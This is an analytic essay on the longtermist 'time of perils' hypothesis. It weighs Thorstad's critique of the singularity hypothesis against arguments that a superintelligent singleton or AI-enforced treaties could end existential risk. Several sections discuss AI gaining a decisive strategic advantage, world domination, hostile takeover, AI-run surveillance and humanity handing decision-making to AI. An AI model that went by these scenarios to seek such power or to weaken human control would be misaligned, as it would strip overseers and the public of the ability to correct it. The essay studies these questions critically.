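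A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom thinks such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background rules and leaving people to run their own affairs. Any singleton, good or bad, could end arms races and solve other problems that separate powers cannot solve because each fears the rest. Thorstad set this possibility aside in his footnote, but many of his critics rely on it.

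### From the first superintelligence to a safe world

The argument has five steps:

1. AI comes to exceed human ability in almost every domain, including the design of better AI.
2. The first system to do so is aligned.
3. That system, or the people who control it, gains a lead so large that no rival can resist.
4. They use the lead to stop anyone else from building hostile AI, releasing engineered pathogens or fighting a catastrophic war.
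5. They go on doing so for as long as civilisation lasts.

Whether any regime could last for millions of years is a separate question. The other steps come mostly from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay, quotes him as defining this as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

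In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a lead of a few months could be enough for one project to dominate the world if AI is improving very quickly. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the ability of AI systems doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is only 19% ahead, which could mean just a modest commercial advantage.

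A power with such a lead might also decline to use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the reasons humans show restraint would not apply to an artificial system. People are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states will rarely risk all their territory to expand it by a tenth, but an AI might not share this reluctance.

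This reasoning applies better to an AI with its own goals than to an aligned one. An AI that faithfully served a cautious government would presumably be cautious too. An aligned system could end the perilous period in this way only if its controllers were willing to impose their will on the world or to let the AI do it for them.

Some influential people do want one side to win such a lead. Aschenbrenner, whose economic model links growth and risk, later wrote *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about AI. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wants democracies to have it, because authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world and control their own people completely. Amodei has written of a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority",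 which would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. A coalition that acted as one and could stop all rivals would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

Unlike wealth or space settlement, a good singleton could act against every danger in Ord's table. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks and reduce many human-made ones, including accidents. If it also governed the world, there would be no rival states to fight a nuclear war, and it could inspect any laboratory able to make a deadly pathogen. Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before other very dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people survive them.

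The argument requires the superintelligence to reduce other existential risks as well as the risk from hostile AI. If those other risks stayed at 7% per century, preventing hostile AI would add little to the value of the future.

### Why AI might be a danger only once

Humanity has no superintelligent defender today, so if the first superintelligence were hostile, it might meet little resistance. A hostile superintelligence that arrived after a friendly one would be in a much weaker position. The friendly system would have had longer to improve, would probably control far more computing power, and could watch for anyone trying to build a competitor. On this view, nearly all the risk from AI comes before the defender is in place.

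The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a one-off risk. It treats natural risks as mostly ongoing and human-made risks as mostly one-off. Since human-made risks are much larger, it concludes that most existential risk comes from going through transitions.

Surviving the arrival of advanced AI may not end the risk from it. People invented nuclear weapons in 1945, and the danger of nuclear war has continued ever since. Similarly, each new AI system, or each crisis between the owners of these systems, could bring a new chance of disaster. Whether AI is a one-off risk depends on whether surviving its arrival leaves something in place that prevents later disasters.

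If risk falls because one aligned superintelligence takes charge, estimates of risk per century can mislead. Rendall makes this criticism of Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, and credits the underlying point to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Rendall argues that treating superintelligence like nuclear war exaggerates the chance that it will eventually destroy humanity.

Projecting this century's risk into the future can greatly understate humanity's chance of survival. Suppose the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, nothing else threatens humanity, and each century there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives if it hasn't already. The risk this century is then 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% every century, humanity would have a 12% chance of surviving for twenty centuries. The true figure is about 80%, because humanity faces the danger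 only once.

Rendall adds that superintelligence may be impossible. He quotes Talbot Page's remark that with a hypothesis of this kind "there is only one 'trial'". If superintelligence is impossible, nobody can build one in this century or the next, and the risk does not accumulate.

These are good objections to projecting one century's risk forward for ever, but weaker objections to Thorstad's time of perils formula, which covers the case of a single dangerous century followed by safety. The formula handles uncertainty about the date badly, but it does not require AI risk to recur. Rendall also accepts that some risk may remain after the first superintelligence unless a benign one gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. So AI risk is a one-off only if there is a singleton, or if defence becomes strong enough to make one unnecessary.

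Bostrom's view of how fast to develop superintelligence also rests on this distinction. He judges the ongoing risks of life before superintelligence to be low compared with the one-off risk of creating it, which favours taking more time. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, questions this judgement. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of an alien civilisation, so something seems to stop life from spreading through space. Hostile AI would be a poor explanation, since an AI that had destroyed its makers could spread through space itself. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, dangers other than AI may therefore be greater than Bostrom thinks. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past (the origin of life may be extremely rare, for instance), so this is only slight evidence of danger.

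### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad briefly addressed the AI argument in October 2025 in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. He said his critics concede that the other arguments for the time of perils fail, then tell him that AI will become so intelligent so quickly that it will deal with every risk. He replied that anyone who attributes such powers to AI without "a singularity story" must explain where those powers come from. He had already published his case against the singularity story.

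In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The hypothesis also holds that this would bring a sharp break in human history.

He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. But he says no one has given enough evidence to expect the long period of accelerating growth that the hypothesis requires, and he concludes that people should think it improbable.

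Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years. Most defenders of the hypothesis have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows hyperbolically. It doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

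### Why he expects growth to slow

Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth in the past is poor evidence that it will continue forever. He gives the example of the world's population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

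He then argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put vastly more people and money into research as research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

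Bottlenecks could also slow the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the computation becomes at most ten times faster. Better AI also needs mines, power stations and chip factories, and it is hard to believe that people could build all of these thousands of times faster. Chips face physical limits too. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more creates heat that engineers struggle to remove.

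Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

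Thorstad also examines the two main philosophical arguments for the hypothesis. David Chalmers claims that any rise in intelligence brings at least a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was not vastly more capable than an average person, helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what will happen after many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed nothing comparable.

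Bostrom's argument uses an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. If a system improves itself, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence then grows exponentially. To get a hyperbolic explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the history of chip research shows that the effort rose greatly, so recalcitrance has been rising.

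That reply defeats Bostrom's use of the historical record. It leaves open how fast AI will improve once AI systems do the research, because the number of researchers could then grow much faster than it ever has.

### Replies to Thorstad

Harris also wrote a summary of this paper, where several commenters objected to the argument. One pointed to work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), which shows how growth can accelerate even though ideas become harder to find.

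Even with diminishing returns to research, AI progress can accelerate if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount needed for each improvement. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third takes less than seven. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes fifteen months and the third nearly nineteen, so progress slows.

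Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said they are one of his reasons for doubt, and that anyone can overcome them in theory by making stronger assumptions about growth. He also objected that the reader was discussing an economic singularity, whereas his paper is about a technological one. Another reader supported him, arguing similarly that AI able to do most human jobs might greatly speed up economic growth, but that this would not prove it intelligent enough to overpower humanity. The singleton argument requires an AI that can overpower its rivals, so a model of economic growth alone cannot establish it.

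Other readers criticized the claim about bottlenecks. One observed that developers can often substitute one resource for another, such as by using computing power to produce more data when they run short, or by training larger systems when better algorithms are hard to find. Another thought the argument proves too much, since bottlenecks did not stop AlphaZero from far surpassing humans at chess and Go. But a program can easily play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately, which isn't possible when building a chip factory or running a clinical trial.

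The same reader suggested that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something more intelligent than themselves. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species to build computers were also near the upper limit of intelligence. This is a good reason to think that AI could far exceed human ability, though it doesn't show how long that would take.

Some defenders now speak of a weak singularity, in which AI reaches human level without accelerating growth or becoming vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that this is "an entirely different claim" and that its supporters should not pretend they never made the stronger one. He is right about the history of the term. But his critics' answer to him about the time of perils only requires AI capable enough to keep humanity safe, which decades of ordinary exponential growth could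 produce.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

AI systems' scores on general tests have risen steadily, which at first seems to fit Thorstad's picture of linear gains. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the new score was above the earlier trend.

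However, a straight line on such an index does not show that intelligence is growing linearly, because the scale has no natural unit. Chess ratings, which Thorstad uses as evidence, have the same problem. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead over an opponent gives a player expected odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives odds of a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises in a straight line therefore improves its odds exponentially. The index can still show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, and one score above the trend is a hint that it has sped up.

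Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement. METR published one in March 2025. It measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. That is sustained exponential growth, but at a constant rate, so it falls short of the accelerating growth in Bostrom's model.

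The evidence on AI doing AI research is more directly relevant, because the singularity hypothesis depends on self-improvement. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which suggests that self-improvement has begun. The finding is also consistent with a large bottleneck. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90% of the work, and a hundredfold speedup would require 99%.

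Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026) gives some idea of what AI still does badly. Epoch's staff tested six recent models on tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

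An AI directing its own improvement would need to be good at these things, so the results support Thorstad's point about bottlenecks as a description of AI in late 2026. They give little indication of how long the weaknesses will last, and two of the Claude models already matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Well-informed people still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI, since a computer can check a formal proof almost at once, whereas AI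 researchers often have to wait for expensive experiments.

Erdil is more doubtful, although he co-wrote the work on accelerating growth that Harris's reader used against Thorstad. In a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Nobody has yet met Thorstad's standard of evidence for the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people within months. But AI progress in 2025 and 2026 showed no sign of the general slowdown he expected, and even Erdil's later date is only fourteen years away.

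### What a delay would cost

The difference between 2030 and 2040 hardly matters for the time of perils hypothesis, because Thorstad's formula measures time in centuries and both dates fall in this one. The following table applies the formula to several rates of growth, assuming that AI ends the perilous period once its intelligence has grown a thousandfold. As before, present risk is 20% per century, the action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, and post-peril risk is 0.1% per century.

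| Growth of AI's intelligence | Time to grow a thousandfold | Perilous period | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's hyperbolic model | 18 months | 1 century | 20v |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years | 1 century | 20v |
| 10% a year | 72 years | 1 century | 20v |
| 2% a year | 350 years | 4 centuries | 10v |

The action is worth the same in the first two rows, although only the first describes a singularity. Even at 2% annual growth, which Thorstad gives as an example of growth far too slow for an intelligence explosion, the action keeps half of its value. It is worth 16v if superintelligence comes in the second century, 8.3v if it comes in the fifth, and 2.8v if it comes in the tenth. Thorstad's case against a sudden leap therefore weakens this route only moderately, unless the obstacles he describes would delay superintelligence by several centuries or prevent it.

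The table may even overstate the danger of waiting, because it repeats the full 20% risk every century. If AI is dangerous only when it arrives, people waiting for it face only the other risks, about 7% per century on Ord's figures. They would then have a 75% chance of surviving four extra centuries, compared with 41% at 20% per century.

A long delay would do more to weaken the case for acting now. Thorstad thinks safety research on today's AI might be useless for systems in the distant future, just as methods designed for older rule-based programs may have little relevance to modern AI. Later generations would also know more and have more money to spend on the problem. So eventual safety might be worth almost as much as it would be without the delay, but work done in 2026 might contribute much less to it.

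Slow growth also makes a singleton less likely. Bostrom accepts that a gradual rise gives competing projects more time to catch up and everyone else more time to react. Thorstad uses this point against the fear that a hostile AI will take over the world, but it applies equally to the hope that a friendly one will. Recent leads have been short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and by November 17 Epoch AI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on the index. A lead of about a week would be decisive only if progress became enormously faster.

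If AI brought a century's progress in a decade, as predicted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, new dangers would arrive quickly along with the benefits. The century from 1925 to 2025 brought penicillin and the discovery of DNA's structure, but also the atomic bomb and modern biological weapons. A project might gain its decisive lead in the same few years that such dangers multiplied, and it would have very little time to learn to use its power well.

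Someone who doubts that AI will ever become so powerful should lower their estimates of both the risk from AI and the chance that AI will protect humanity, though not necessarily by the same amount. A hostile system has to succeed only once to cause an existential catastrophe, but a protector must keep succeeding against every kind of threat for as long as humanity is to survive.

### The price is concentrated power

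If one state turns bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. Bostrom has always acknowledged that the main drawback of a singleton is the loss of these remedies, since a single power controls everything. A good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but he warns that trying to create one by force could be dangerous in a world with several strong powers.

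A permanent world tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so anyone who hopes a singleton will end the perilous period has to count the chance of a bad one as part of the risk. Expected-value calculations with astronomical values make it easy to accept too much of that risk. Suppose that, without a singleton, existential risk would settle at 1% per century, which makes the future worth 99v. A good singleton would reduce the risk to 0.01%, which makes the future worth 9,999v. If a permanent tyranny is worth zero, creating the singleton has the higher expected value as long as the chance of tyranny is below 99%. If tyranny is as bad as the future under a good singleton is good, the limit is still almost 50%.

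Hardly anyone would accept such a gamble on behalf of the whole world, and a would-be dictator could use the same calculation to justify seizing power. The calculation depends entirely on the promised fall in risk from 1% to 0.01%, and nobody has evidence for that fall nearly as strong as the evidence of what unchecked rulers have done.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly about who should hold such power. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains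 its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, even if lives depend on the task. Axios stood by its report.

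Amodei's distinction is sound for a car but hard to apply to a singleton's work. Preventing every engineered pandemic and every hostile AI could be called a task, but it would also require the power to inspect any laboratory or data centre in the world and to overrule any government that refused, which is a large part of governing.

Keeping humans in charge, as Wang and Altman want, does not remove the problem either. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence with a decisive lead would be a singleton, and everyone else would depend on how its leaders behaved. Democratic control is a better safeguard, but no electorate includes the whole world. If the United States held the lead, a superintelligence that faithfully followed American voters would still rule about 96% of humanity without their consent.

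## Risk falls because AI systems keep lasting agreements in force

Rival powers that would never accept a single ruler might still agree to shared rules if each could be sure the others would keep them. Carl Shulman gives this as one reason he expects risk to fall. He suggests that the same AI police systems could enforce treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expects the world to pass through one unstable arrangement after another until it reaches a stable one.

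Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admitted that the claim about stability was among the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Shulman and Lukas Finnveden have since written a long report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

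### Why the world might settle

Shulman expects eventual stability because even a small chance of reaching it each century adds up over time. If the world has a 10% chance each century of entering an arrangement that nothing later disturbs, it has a 65% chance of doing so within ten centuries and is almost certain to do so within a hundred.

This makes stability likely but gives no reason to think the stable outcome will be safe, since extinction is the most stable outcome. If humanity faces a 20% risk of catastrophe each century, and the survivors then have a 10% chance of settling into lasting safety, the chance of ever reaching safety is only about 29%. If the chance of settling is 50% per century, the figure rises to about 67%. The argument therefore works only if stable, safe arrangements are easy to reach and can be reached soon.

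No government has lasted for anything like the required time, but Finnveden and colleagues answer that the usual causes of collapse may disappear. These causes include conquest, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and coups, which succeed when soldiers change sides. New technology can also bring change, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer if nobody aged, so stopping aging would not be enough. A lasting institution would also have to be safe from conquest, rebellion and new technology.

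### How AI could preserve an agreement

The people who write a treaty cannot foresee every case, and after they die nobody can ask them what they meant. An AI system could spend a long time learning what the parties intended, including how they would want to treat thousands of unusual cases. Later generations could then consult an exact copy of the system. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

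Digital copies can remain exact because computers can detect and correct errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies of the data and trust the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Regular repairs stop errors from building up. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and the most common answer is used in the next.

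An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep its data, AI systems and equipment in many places. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

The institution would also need staff who shared its aims. Human officials have their own ambitions, and each generation replaces the last. AI systems could do all the essential work without ageing, and their managers could test them in simulated crises before trusting them with real ones. This would require aligning the AI systems, though that may be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and that an institution without serious rivals could use slow, expensive methods to make sure its AI was loyal. Competing powers would find that harder, because any that tested its systems more carefully than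 the others might fall behind.

The report's main conclusion is that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Most of the leading military and economic powers would have to create the institution together and let it defend itself against outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues do not argue that anyone will do this. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a society could last that long without any further progress. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

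An institution that no country can resist is much like Bostrom's singleton, even if no person or machine governs everything through it. But countries would create it by agreement instead of submitting to whoever gained a decisive lead. Its task could also be much narrower, since it might do no more than prevent the use of certain weapons and leave taxes, laws and almost everything else to separate governments.

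MacAskill describes a version without any central institution. Two countries could each put AI in charge of enforcing a treaty at home, after verifying that every military and police AI system and robot on both sides would obey it. This would require large advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. MacAskill thinks that it is possible in principle and that both sides would probably want some such treaties, because war and economic conflict waste resources they could otherwise share.

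### What lasting means in numbers

At Ord's standard of a constant one-in-a-million risk per century, humanity would last a hundred million years on average. It would have a 99% chance of surviving the first million years and a 37% chance of surviving the full hundred million.

The table below gives the highest constant risk of failure an agreement could have for each length of time it should last. The last column uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in a single dangerous century, if post-peril risk equals the figure in the second column.

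| Aim | Highest risk per century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years | 6.7% | 0.3v |
| 50% chance of lasting a million years | 1 in 14,000 | 290v |
| 90% chance of lasting a million years | 1 in 95,000 | 1,900v |
| 90% chance of lasting a billion years | 1 in 95 million | 1.9 million v |

An agreement that lasted millions of years would greatly support the astronomical value thesis, so it would not need to last trillions. One that lasted a thousand years would provide almost no support, even though it would be a great success by historical standards.

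The figures are too pessimistic in that they rest on the assumption that humanity ends when the agreement does. People might survive its collapse and make another, although a recurring danger would still limit the value of the future. The figures are also too optimistic, because post-peril risk includes every danger that the agreement does not cover.

### Values that drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software never dies either, but it changes and "consistently rots".

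Old software usually fails because the systems around it have changed, even when its code is intact. An AI institution could likewise keep its original aims exactly, but it would have to apply them to a world that the people who wrote them never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is difficult. To do its work, AI has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning could change them.

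They propose several safeguards. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, so that the system deciding had no long history in which to drift. It could give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Systems with little experience could supervise those with more, and the institution could regularly reset them all. It could also prevent its AI from ever considering an argument that kept causing trouble. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

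These safeguards work well against random errors. Suppose the institution makes one decision a year that could wreck the agreement. The risk stays below one in a million per century only if each decision has less than a one in 100 million chance of doing so. If each reviewer independently errs 1% of the time, a majority of nine reviewers errs about once in 80 million decisions, and a majority of eleven about once in 2 billion.

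But copies of the same AI are likely to share weaknesses. If one decision in 10,000 involved an argument that misled every copy, the risk would be about 1% per century however many copies reviewed each decision. Testing could find some of these weaknesses, but nobody could be sure it had found them all. Finnveden and colleagues say they know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also say they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. Rethink Priorities lists permanent alignment as a separate premise of the AI version of the hypothesis and thinks this premise needs much more research.

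### Powers that pull apart

A treaty between equals may not survive once one becomes much stronger. In a comment on Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a reader objects that those who lock in their values will lose to those who can still change.

That problem is serious for any country that binds itself alone, but less serious for an agreement that covers every major power and is backed by enough force to restrain newcomers. Finnveden and colleagues add that when AI can pursue any goal equally well, different values may give a group little advantage. A small group would then have no obvious way to overtake a coalition that already controlled most of the world's resources. This reply is weakest for a treaty that limits AI itself, because a country that secretly broke the limit would gain the ability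 it needed to defeat the enforcers.

The agreement would not have to be permanent from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a regime uses each period in power to secure a longer one. He imagines a world government that can expect to last 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40. If each period carried a 10% chance of collapse, the regime would have about a 12% chance of lasting through twenty periods, or some 10 million years. Its yearly risk of collapse would halve each time the period doubled.

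This reply applies better to a single government than to a treaty, because a government can strengthen its own position whenever it likes. Rivals bound by a treaty would have to agree to each further step, and the side that expected to become stronger would have a reason to refuse.

### Disasters and rebels

Natural disasters seem unlikely to destroy an AI institution. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did most of its global damage by filling the air with dust that blocked the sun. AI running on nuclear power or stored energy could survive that, and biological viruses can't infect it. The brightening sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth in 1 to 2 billion years, but the institution would have plenty of time to spread to other stars.

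However, this protects the institution better than it protects people, who need food and can catch diseases. A treaty could remain in force even after famine or a pandemic had killed everyone it was meant to protect. A rich society could store enough food for several years of reduced sunlight and build defences against pandemics, but the treaty would have to require these measures.

The time of perils hypothesis can be true even if no agreement lasts forever. Hanson thinks nothing would, because even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also consider aliens the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable society, and cite models in which the first meeting is probably billions of years away. A billion years is 10 million centuries, ten times the average future that Ord uses to illustrate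 existential security.

Unknown dangers are harder to address. Rethink Priorities lists their absence as one of its premises and notes that new technologies could bring threats nobody has thought of yet. An institution could ban research that looked dangerous, or wait until nothing important was left to invent, but either way it would have to recognise the danger in time.

Rebels would have little chance against an institution whose soldiers, engineers and power-station workers were all loyal machines. People could not stop it by going on strike, and it could afford to watch them closely. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Using one such system to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell sixfold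 per decade, the slow end of the historical range, the annual cost would drop to about $3 trillion after thirty years.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary. The institution might need to control only the most destructive weapons, the growth of rival powers and unauthorised journeys into space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because an attack on one highly centralised system could cause damage that a more divided world would avoid.

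People might also want to redesign the agreement peacefully. Its founders could allow changes only through approved methods, such as a vote. Later generations could then correct mistakes, but they could also vote to abolish the protections. If a treaty came up for renewal once a century and had a 99% chance of passing each time, it would last about a hundred centuries on average. To last a million centuries, it would need to be almost certain of approval every time, or have some protections that voters couldn't change.

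### Does anything done now last?

MacAskill argues that present actions can have lasting effects without causing or preventing extinction, although many people think such effects will fade over long periods. He thinks that institutions run by AI, immortal leaders, the ability to design the values of new beings, and the division of distant stars among the first settlers could all have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

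MacAskill also questions whether human extinction would end civilisation permanently. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Aliens might also settle this part of the universe. He suggests that such replacements could make preventing human extinction worth perhaps 75% less than people assume. This would divide the values in Thorstad's models by four, a much smaller effect than changing post-peril risk from 1% to one in a million.

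Hanson replies that lasting control requires a power that both keeps its values stable and takes over the world. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could achieve this, the sudden leap in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Hanson, like Thorstad, doubts. MacAskill's later essay partly answers him by describing regimes that gradually become more secure and treaties between countries, neither of which requires a sudden leap. However, MacAskill still expects AI's abilities to rise rapidly and put one country or alliance far ahead.

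If no institution can hold its values for a million years, then neither a tyranny nor a treaty that keeps humanity safe can last that long. Those who rely on lasting agreements therefore have to accept that permanent tyranny is also possible. Tyranny may be easier to achieve, because a dictator needs nobody's consent, while a treaty needs the agreement of rivals who distrust one another.

### A stable order with bad values

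MacAskill imagines Stalin making AI copies of his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Unless outsiders interfered, such a regime could have lasted indefinitely. It might not even have needed to spy on its citizens, because a ruler with sufficiently advanced technology could design new people to love the regime.

A permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so the chance that one begins this century is part of present risk, r. The technology that could make later centuries safe may therefore raise r.

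Suppose only the present century is perilous. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r) × v/r_l. Without lasting agreements, let r be 20% and r_l be 1%, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 100v, or 80v. Now suppose AI makes possible lasting agreements that lower r_l to 0.01%, but also gives would-be tyrants a way to make their rule permanent, which raises r to 30%. The future is then worth 0.7 × 10,000v, or 7,000v.

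On these figures, the fall in later risk adds far more value than the higher present risk removes. But if the agreements failed and r_l stayed at 1%, the future would be worth only 70v, less than before. The agreements would have to bring r_l below about 0.9% to make up for the higher present risk.

The same figures also support waiting to make permanent agreements. Suppose people made only temporary agreements this century, which kept r at 20%, and left the permanent ones to the next century. If that century carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, including bad lock-in, the future would be worth 0.8 × (v + 0.95 × 10,000v), or about 7,600v. Waiting would be better than hurrying as long as that risk was below 12.5%.

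Temporary agreements would also have to stop anyone from locking in their own values in the meantime. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger that a central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values could itself lock those values in.

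An agreement could also do lasting harm that falls short of catastrophe, which neither r nor r_l would measure. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that lowers this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It also makes society more authoritarian and less diverse, which reduces the value of the future by 5% at every later time. The government does more harm than good overall, because a 99% chance of a future at full value is worth more than the certainty of one at 95% of that value.

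Their example depends on the danger lasting just one century. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in every century, humanity could expect to last only about a hundred centuries without the government, and losing 5% of the value would be small compared with the benefit of removing the risk permanently. A permanent agreement that sacrifices some value is therefore easier to justify when nothing else is likely to end the danger.

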